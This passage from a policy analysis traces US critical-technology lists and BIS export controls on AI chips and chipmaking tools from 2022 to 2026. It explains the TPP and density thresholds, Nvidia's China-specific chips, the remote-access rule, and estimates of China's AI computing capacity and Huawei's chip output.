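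Staffing was a weaker constraint than it seems. For the 2021 budget, BIS asked for only five more posts to do this work. A GAO review of its resources recorded congressional concern that the bureau could not keep up, since it had also taken over control of some firearms exports from the State Department and was applying many more controls to Russia and China. A small staff explains why rules on peptide synthesizers were slow. But BIS wrote the far more complicated chip rule of October 2022 outside the Section 1758 process, after officials had decided what they wanted to stop, which suggests that choosing a target was harder than drafting the rule.

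### The White House lists, 2020 to 2026

While BIS was searching, the White House went back to making priority lists like those of the 1990s. Its *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) had an annex of 20 areas that departments had named to the National Security Council's staff as priorities for their own missions. Under the strategy, the United States was to lead in the highest-priority areas, work as a peer with allies in others, and manage risk in the rest. The annex listed the areas alphabetically and did not assign them to these three levels.

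| Date | Areas | How officials compiled it | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | Departments named priorities for their own missions | First list, without subfields |
| February 2022 | 19 | An interagency subcommittee revised it | Added subfields, hypersonics, directed energy, nuclear and renewable energy, and financial technology |
| February 2024 | 18 | Experts from 18 agencies and offices reached consensus | Added navigation and timing, merged the energy areas |
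| August 2026 | 14 | The White House science office included it in a wider strategy | Dropped gas turbine engines, batteries and renewable energy |

The White House updated its list of critical and emerging technologies in 2022 (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Updated Critical And Emerging Technologies List*). Mondaq's *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* says the list would help guide export controls, investment reviews and efforts to encourage scientific study. But the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) says the list should not be treated as a priority list for either policy or funding.

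The 2024 procedure helps explain the caution. Each agency's experts proposed subfields that their own organisation thought might be critical, and the group then agreed on the result. Agencies gained by adding their own subjects and lost nothing by accepting those of others. As in 1995, a limit on headings did little to restrict what went under them, and the 18 areas had about 120 subfields, including carbon management and sensors for the building sector.

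The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) is firmer. It lists 14 areas and 87 subfields, and the White House tells agencies to devote part of their research to keeping the American lead in each one. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, notes that it is the first document under that title since the Clinton administration's in 1995. BIS reproduces the 14 areas on the same page as its register, with AI renamed "super intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, traces the wording to President Trump's attempt to rebrand the field. Being on the list does not in itself mean that a technology needs an export licence.

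Most entries in all four versions are too broad to score. The best exception is "aero-engine technologies", which the White House listed in 2020 and kept, as gas turbine engines, in 2022 and 2024. The entry counts as a hit because Washington briefly cut off engine supplies in 2025. The 2026 list dropped gas turbines. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that it also omits batteries, although Beijing had restricted exports of its battery-making technology only a year earlier. This suggests that recent use as leverage had little influence on what officials kept.

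One subfield, on replacing alloys that depend on rare earths or other critical minerals with alloys made from more abundant minerals, was a response to a cutoff. It was listed late, after China's 2025 rare-earth controls had already stopped car factories. The list does not identify any chokepoints, though elsewhere in the strategy the White House asks for continuing assessments to identify "technology-based single points of failure", which is close to a search for chokepoints.

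The Pentagon kept separate lists. Its research chiefs named 11 priority areas under the first Trump administration, 14 in 2022 and later six, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. A 2018 law required the defense secretary to list the programmes and technologies most in need of protection from theft and illegal export. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* reports that some military officials had found earlier such efforts too broad to guide protection. Licensing officers had found a similar problem with the militarily critical list. The Pentagon sent the new list to other agencies in January 2021, but as of November 2024 it had not developed measures of whether the protection worked.

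Priorities also change faster than supply chains. *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, counts mentions of technologies on 112 lists that had appeared since SCSP's first survey in 2022. On American lists, mentions of advanced networks had fallen by 57 percent and those of autonomy and robotics by 40 percent, while mentions of AI had surged after the arrival of ChatGPT. Dependence on a foreign supplier rarely changes that much in two years, so these counts are a fair guide to what officials and investors are excited about but a poor guide to what a rival could cut off.

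### Lists in Europe, Japan and China

The European Commission listed ten critical technology areas in October 2023 and asked member states to begin with four: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Its criteria were how transformative a technology was, whether it had both civilian and military uses, and whether governments could use it to violate human rights. The Commission's raw-materials experts had been calculating supply concentration since 2010, but the Commission did not use it as a criterion for the technology list.

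Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 separated the two questions, with one list of products whose supply the government wants to secure and another of technologies whose development it wants to support. The product list covers items that are important to daily life or the economy and for which Japan depends, or risks depending, too heavily on foreign sources. The first version, in December 2022, had eleven entries, including antibiotics, fertiliser and permanent magnets. The choice of magnets proved correct when China restricted magnet exports in 2025, although the 2010 rare-earth crisis had given Japan ample warning.

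China's best-known plan, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015. Its ten sectors were as broad as anything on the American lists and included new materials, railway equipment and farm machinery. Unlike those lists, it set numerical targets, such as making 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025.

Estimates of the plan's success depend on what people count. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* checked more than 260 of its goals and found that China had met over 86 percent. Bloomberg's researchers looked at 13 key technologies and judged China a world leader in five and catching up fast in seven. Chips were the main exception. The research firm TechInsights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, produced less than a quarter of the value of the country's chip market in 2023, against a goal of 70 percent by 2025. The Chinese engineers' ratings of 2026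 were similarly mixed. A tally that gives farm machinery and chips equal weight can reach 86 percent even while China still relies on foreign chips, its most dangerous dependence.

In *What's in a Tech List?*, SCSP's 2022 survey of 78 lists, Maykish, Kukura and Ellis credit China with having "translated lists into strategy". As evidence, they note that Chinese start-ups worth more than a billion dollars shifted towards AI, cars and hardware after Beijing published its plans. That is suggestive, but American start-ups also moved towards AI, cybersecurity and data management in those years without a comparable plan. The stronger argument for the Chinese approach is that its planners set targets that outsiders could check, which no White House list since 2020 has done.

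### The National Network pilot

*Securing America's Future* (2023), from the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, contains the main American proposal for replacing consensus with data. The National Science Foundation funded the network's pilot year after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 called for a national technology strategy. Scholars from many universities took part, and they found that the government lacked timely information about who could make what around the world. Programmes that had gathered such information from people on the ground had shrunk or, like Project Socrates in 1990, closed.

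The scholars recommended a small, fast assessment office, modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA, that would serve both Congress and the executive branch. Programme managers with deep knowledge of a field would serve limited terms, choose the most important problems, and assemble teams of economists, engineers and data scientists to work on them. The managers would match the method to the problem, because a technology still in the laboratory needs different evidence from one already in factories.

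The plan addresses the main failing of the White House lists, which is that agencies nominate their own subjects and nobody has to show the evidence. An office with its own analysts could rank dependencies and explain the ranking, but much would depend on what it measured. One of the pilot's demonstrations compared countries' scientific papers and found that China had the largest share of those that opened new lines of research. It also estimated that the United States and China would both produce substantially less science if their researchers stopped working together. These results matter for research policy, but scientific papers would not have shown an official who refined the world's gallium. To find chokepoints, the office would need production and purchasing records. Companies guard these closely, and GAO's experts were already asking the government to collect them in 1994.

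The National Science Foundation took up part of the idea. Its programme on Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes, announced in 2023, funds research on how investments affect the progress of a technology. The White House's August 2026 strategy calls for regular assessments of emerging technologies but does not set up the rapid assessment office or any other body to carry them out. It also does not explain how officials chose the 14 areas.

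## Which AI chips and chipmaking tools were controlled, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and some of the machines that make advanced chips, and said it would refuse most applications. In four years of searching under Section 1758, it had produced no comparable controls. BIS has since rewritten the October 2022 controls several times, mainly because companies kept finding ways around them. The latest version, of 19 November 2026, depends much more on who uses a chip than the first one did.

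### How officials settled on AI chips

Advocates of the controls focused first on suppliers. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, urged the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had argued since 2020 that this would keep China dependent on imported chips. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff in 2021.

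They could point to a supply chain with very few companies at each stage:

- Nvidia designed most of the chips that developers used to train large AI models. AMD, also American, was the main alternative on the open market.
- TSMC manufactured about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's.
- ASML was the only maker of EUV lithography machines.
- Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sold most of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

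Each stage met the definition of a chokepoint. Huawei had designed a rival AI chip, the Ascend 910, but the foreign direct product rule had forced TSMC to stop making it in 2020, and no Chinese factory could match TSMC. The same rule let Washington restrict sales by the foreign companies in the supply chain.

In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the follow-up to the October 2022 rule, cited the speech as a preview of the policy.

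BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rule on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to model nuclear explosions, design hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and track its own citizens. A year later, BIS explained that it had meant to control "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and Chinese companies did not make. That criterion is close to the definition of a chokepoint, and no White House priority list since 1991 had used one like it.

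BIS first acted by sending Nvidia and AMD letters in late August 2022 that limited their exports (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Such letters let the bureau require a licence from one company before it has written a rule for everyone.

For the October rule, BIS used its general powers under the Export Control Reform Act and controlled the items for "regional stability", a reason that does not require other countries' agreement. It said it had not used Section 1758 for the chipmaking machines because the need was urgent and that process includes a public comment period. It also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, even if the goods involved were entirely foreign, relying on the government's power over support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that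 China had merged its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an American engineer could not know where a factory's chips would end up.

### Two limits drawn around one chip

The new control-list entry, 3A090, covered only chips that reached a speed of 4,800, in the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS included the second limit because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

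The formula for TPP, which BIS put into its final form in 2023, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result.

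Nvidia's H100, which many developers used for large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its MacTOPS is half of that, 494.75, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, but only roughly 2,100 with 32-bit numbers, which it processes at about 67 trillion operations a second. The highest result counts, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the limit. Exporters can't use the headline speeds on Nvidia's data sheet directly, because those are doubled on the assumption that the chip can skip zeros, an effect BIS excludes.

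The limits closely matched the specifications of an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Its TPP is 4,992, 4 percent above the limit, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Nvidia could get under the limits by reducing just one of these numbers. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800.

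Both chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals and were legal to sell. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that some chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth limit, so the A800 and H800 became controlled on speed alone. Customers could have got around a speed limit by buying four chips, each a quarter as fast, so BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

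The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. If Nvidia cut that design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence under the 2023 rule. Cutting the design into ten would give chips with a TPP of 1,583, just under the lowest limit, but the customer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

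| Tier | Speed and density of chips for data centres | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS will presumably refuse |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded that limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

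Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds to show how each product compared with the thresholds in the rules.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
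| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The density limit made the workaround expensive but didn't prevent it. The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its computing speed. However, it has full-speed links and faster memory than the H100. Memory often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, as opposed to training one.

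BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The 2023 rule therefore extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, where BIS expected to approve most applications. The rule also required a licence to sell anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

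### What officials listed late

Three important gaps stayed open longer, and BIS or its allies acted on each one after Chinese companies had time to buy what they needed.

BIS did not control high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, 26 months after it had restricted the chips that depend on it. The 2022 entry measured how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips "other than volatile memories", which excluded the connection to its own memory, and total processing performance (TPP) ignores memory as well. A Chinese designer could therefore buy the same memory stacks that Nvidia used. The December 2024 rule also covered more chipmaking machines and clarified the treatment of software keys, the codes that unlock programs a customer already has.

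Lithography took almost as long. The Wassenaar list already covered EUV machines, but a factory can also make advanced chips with the previous generation of machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through water, by exposing each layer several times. The October 2022 rule did not list these older machines. Its entry for chipmaking tools covered machines that deposit thin films, such as those that fill very narrow holes with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps. A separate end-use control covered any item under American jurisdiction going to an advanced Chinese chip factory, but most of what ASML and the Japanese companies sold was outside that jurisdiction.

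Allied governments followed in stages. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced water-immersion machines in September. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over two slightly older ASML models if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over licensing those a year later. Huawei's August 2023 phone, with its SMIC processor, had already shown what the older machines could do. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, senators are considering a bill to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

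The third gap was at foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024, analysts at the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that denied doing business with Huawei. A foundry has the design and the customer's assurances, but it cannot see where the finished chips go. Toshiba Machine had exploited much the same weakness in the 1980s.

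In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced processor they handle is an AI chip of the most restricted kind. An amendment published in April 2026 lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packaging companies, and designers that meet set criteria (BIS, 2026). The control now depends on BIS knowing which designers are honest, rather than on customers' accounts of their own products.

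These cases are hard to score under the strict definitions of a hit and a late listing, because the United States listed each item and cut it off at the same time. But the delays mattered in practice, and they followed a pattern in which BIS controlled the finished chip first, then its memory, then the factories that could copy it. An official looking for the scarcest inputs might have started with the memory and the chipmaking machines.

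### The H20, the H200 and a change of theory

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost any country, with terms that varied by country group. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule.

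Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance that BIS published in place of the AI Diffusion Rule on the day it rescinded the rule. BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips might violate American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. BIS also warned that selling chips to anyone who would train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies might need a licence, if the seller knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

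US policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which amounted to a ban. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

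In January 2026, a new rule (BIS 2026) moved applications to sell chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. An independent laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales. Applicants must also name the chips' remote users and prevent unauthorised access.

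The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and 6.7 times that of the H20, which the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. The rule names one other example, AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published figures, that chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so officials seem to have set the limits just above an existing product. The Bush administration apparently did something similar in 2002, when it set the computer limit at exactly the speed of a popular server. Both limits reflect a commercial decision more than an estimate of military risk.

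BIS cited American leadership in AI as its reason. Selling China good chips while withholding the best ones is close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had rejected in 2022. One argument for it is that Chinese customers who buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But it uses the chokepoint to gain income and influence, whereas the 2022 rule used it to deny China the technology, and a single threshold cannot be designed well for both purposes.

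### The rule on remote access

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and know-how, and a customer in Shanghai who uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet does not receive the chip. One respondent to the October 2022 rule pointed this out, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. The House of Representatives later passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

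The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, the Associated Press reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

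BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS still has no power over the rental of computing power, so it regulates the chips used to provide it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

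A data centre can serve such customers with up to 757 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, without exceeding the limit of 12 million. The common rounding to 760 is fair. The maximum is the same for the H200. For Nvidia's later B200, whose TPP is roughly 40,000, it is about 300, so the permitted number of chips falls as chips improve, while the permitted computing power stays the same.

This is a modest amount by current standards, but it is useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. On 757 chips of similar speed, that run would take a little over five months. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers without exceeding the limit at any of them.

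Officials anticipated some workarounds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting one cluster among three buildings with fast connections. The old limits on computer speed had failed partly because they applied to single machines and buyers connected several. The control also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and a manufacturer cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign product. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat.

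The rule also restored the 2023 rule's licence requirements for about forty countries, which BIS had not enforced since it dropped the Diffusion Rule. It extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, and BIS threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption about Chinese designers' chips, and it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights.

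### From listing items to controlling uses

End-use controls were part of the policy from the start. In 2022 BIS required a licence for many items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching that speed took about 10,300 A100s or 2,900 H100s. But the policy relied mainly on the chip entry. Since then, BIS has looked more closely at the buyer with almost every rule change.

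| Date | What BIS added to the test |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The chip's speed and links; whether the item was for a supercomputer or advanced factory in China |
| October 2023 | Density; where the buyer or its parent has its headquarters, wherever the buyer operates |
| January 2025 | Who designed the chip that a foundry is making |
| September 2025 | Whether blacklisted companies own at least half of the buyer |
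| January 2026 | Memory bandwidth, the volume of sales and the identity of remote users |
| November 2026 | How much computing power a data centre provides to customers from embargoed countries |

In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. A few weeks later, in November, BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year, with the option of an extension, during the trade truce with China.

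The headquarters test has proved more durable, although BIS had to restate it. When the bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that it did and that it predated the rule. The requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries even when they operate outside China (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

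The November 2026 rule goes further than the May 2025 guidance, which applied only if a seller knew that a model would be used for weapons or military intelligence. Few sellers would ever know that, but under the new rule it is enough to know where the customers are based and how much computing power they get. Officials have in effect stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian users in China, which they had already failed to do with supercomputers in the 1990s.

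Redesigning a chip, as was done with the A800, doesn't get around controls of this kind, because they depend on who is using it. But an exporter can read TPP off a data sheet, whereas to apply the new rule it has to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. A company can hide its ownership by setting up a new parent in another country in a few weeks. However, a cloud provider bills its customers and keeps logs, so it has far better records than an inspector visiting a computer in Changsha had in the 1990s.

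### Industry's objections and the government's replies

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them in 2023. One commenter said that very few people could understand the rule, and expected smaller firms to break it by accident or give up legal sales out of caution. BIS denied that the rule was so obscure, but conceded that its measure of speed was ambiguous and replaced it with the TPP formula. The complaint was fair, since BIS wrote in one of its own replies that entry 3A090 would keep the limit on data transfer between chips, but the new text of the entry contains no such limit.

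Others warned that the controls would create competitors. Foreign manufacturers would remove American parts and software to escape the foreign direct product rule, and Chinese suppliers would take over the market that Americans had left. One commenter reported that the controls had already significantly boosted Chinese makers of materials. The warning about competitors is the most serious objection, since Japan lost much of its hydrogen fluoride business in South Korea in this way. BIS acknowledged that Chinese companies might try to fill the gaps and asked the public what they could make. It refused to narrow the foreign direct product rule but promised to watch for manufacturers designing out American content. BIS did not dispute that the controls could create competitors, but argued that the military danger justified the commercial risk.

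That case depends on how much China's armed forces need advanced chips. A commenter cited research showing that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. BIS accepted this for some weapons, but argued that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. It did not estimate how long a shortage would delay this work. In 1998, GAO had criticised the Commerce Department for much the same omission.

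Companies also asked BIS to consult them before it acted. The bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts. This argument holds for goods that buyers can store, and Huawei did stockpile chips before its supply ended in 2020. It is weaker for remote access because rented computing time can't be stored, although a data centre can rush to buy chips. BIS nevertheless used the same emergency procedure in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it relied on the 2018 Act to skip prior notice and comment.

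BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so industry's objections are only beginning to arrive. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include technology companies, lists the 12,000,000 limit and the way BIS adds up linked data centres as key issues for industry to consider commenting on. It also thinks some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies could be challenged. Those rentals are the urgent matter for operators, because a data centre that was already over the limit when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

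## What the chip controls have done so far

Four years of chip controls have produced enough evidence to check their effects, though it is much stronger on some points than others. China may have got fewer AI chips, its AI may have fallen behind, and its companies may have built substitutes faster than they otherwise would have. These effects need separate checks, because a country with fewer chips can still keep up if its engineers use them well, and a shortage that hurts now can create customers for domestic chipmakers, who may later end it.

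Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations a second. By this measure, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as 0.15. The unit ignores memory and software, so it understates the H20, whose main strength is its memory.

### How many chips China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Their share had been falling. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter. The estimate for China covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that mainland customers bought openly.

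A newsletter on Chinese technology tried to count everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips, those of smaller Chinese designers and those they rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at these figures:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total (20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
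| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 5% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 5% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

About 86 percent of the computing power that China bought legally came in chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to the American limits. The A800 and H800 made up a third of it, although they could be sold legally for only about a year.

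A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates capacity from the computing power that Chinese models need and also gets 2.8 million. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the article calculates a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumes that China uses only 20 percent of its capacity at any time. Assuming 40 percent would give 1.4 million.

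Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China normally brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, without the controls, they might own about a fifth of the world's AI chips instead of a twentieth. Counting smuggled and rented chips, China has the use of 14 percent, still well short of a fifth. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's figure describes the market before the AI boom and Google makes chips that it has never sold to China in quantity. Still, China clearly got fewer chips, and this is the best-supported effect of the controls.

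### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its new Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, puts China's output lower, at 1 to 2 percent of American production.

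The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how its engineers have worked around the shortage:

- 750,000 chips use slower, ordinary memory, which a Chinese company can make in quantity.
- 430,000 are older Ascend 910C chips with Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
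- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

By December 2024, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Chinese companies had bought over 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei has also had to design around manufacturing defects. If defects fall evenly across a silicon wafer, the share of chips without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

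where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Suppose D is 0.2. Then 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would work, but 45 percent of pieces measuring 400. Those are the approximate sizes of the two processor pieces in the 910C and the 950. TSMC reportedly made many of the larger ones, and Huawei now depends on SMIC, whose process is less mature. The smaller pieces cost speed. On Epoch AI's figures the 910C matches about three-quarters of an H100, so Huawei's newest chip is slower on paper than the one it replaces.

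SMIC's capacity limits Ascend production less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the need for Ascend chips at 20,000 wafers a month at most, while SMIC could process at least 45,000 a month by the end of 2025.

Huawei would compare far worse with Nvidia if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips will have raised its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. The 2028 gap is only 32 times in how fast the chips can read memory, which matters more for running models than for training them.

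Satellite pictures of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of its largest for AI, help check these production estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted and measured the cooling equipment on its roofs. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity shows how much power the chips inside can draw. They estimated 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings, three of them already running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside.

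The Horinger data centre in China is estimated to hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites helps show which country can train the largest models, but it doesn't give the ratio of the two countries' total capacity, since China could have many mid-sized sites.

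Horinger also probably runs largely on foreign parts that Huawei obtained before the foundry and memory loopholes closed, since Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC silicon and Korean memory in the 910C. The site is limited by chip supply rather than electricity, which the controls do not cover. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast Chinese expansion of power supply that could help narrow the gap with the US. Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but China still needs a supply of them.

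### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

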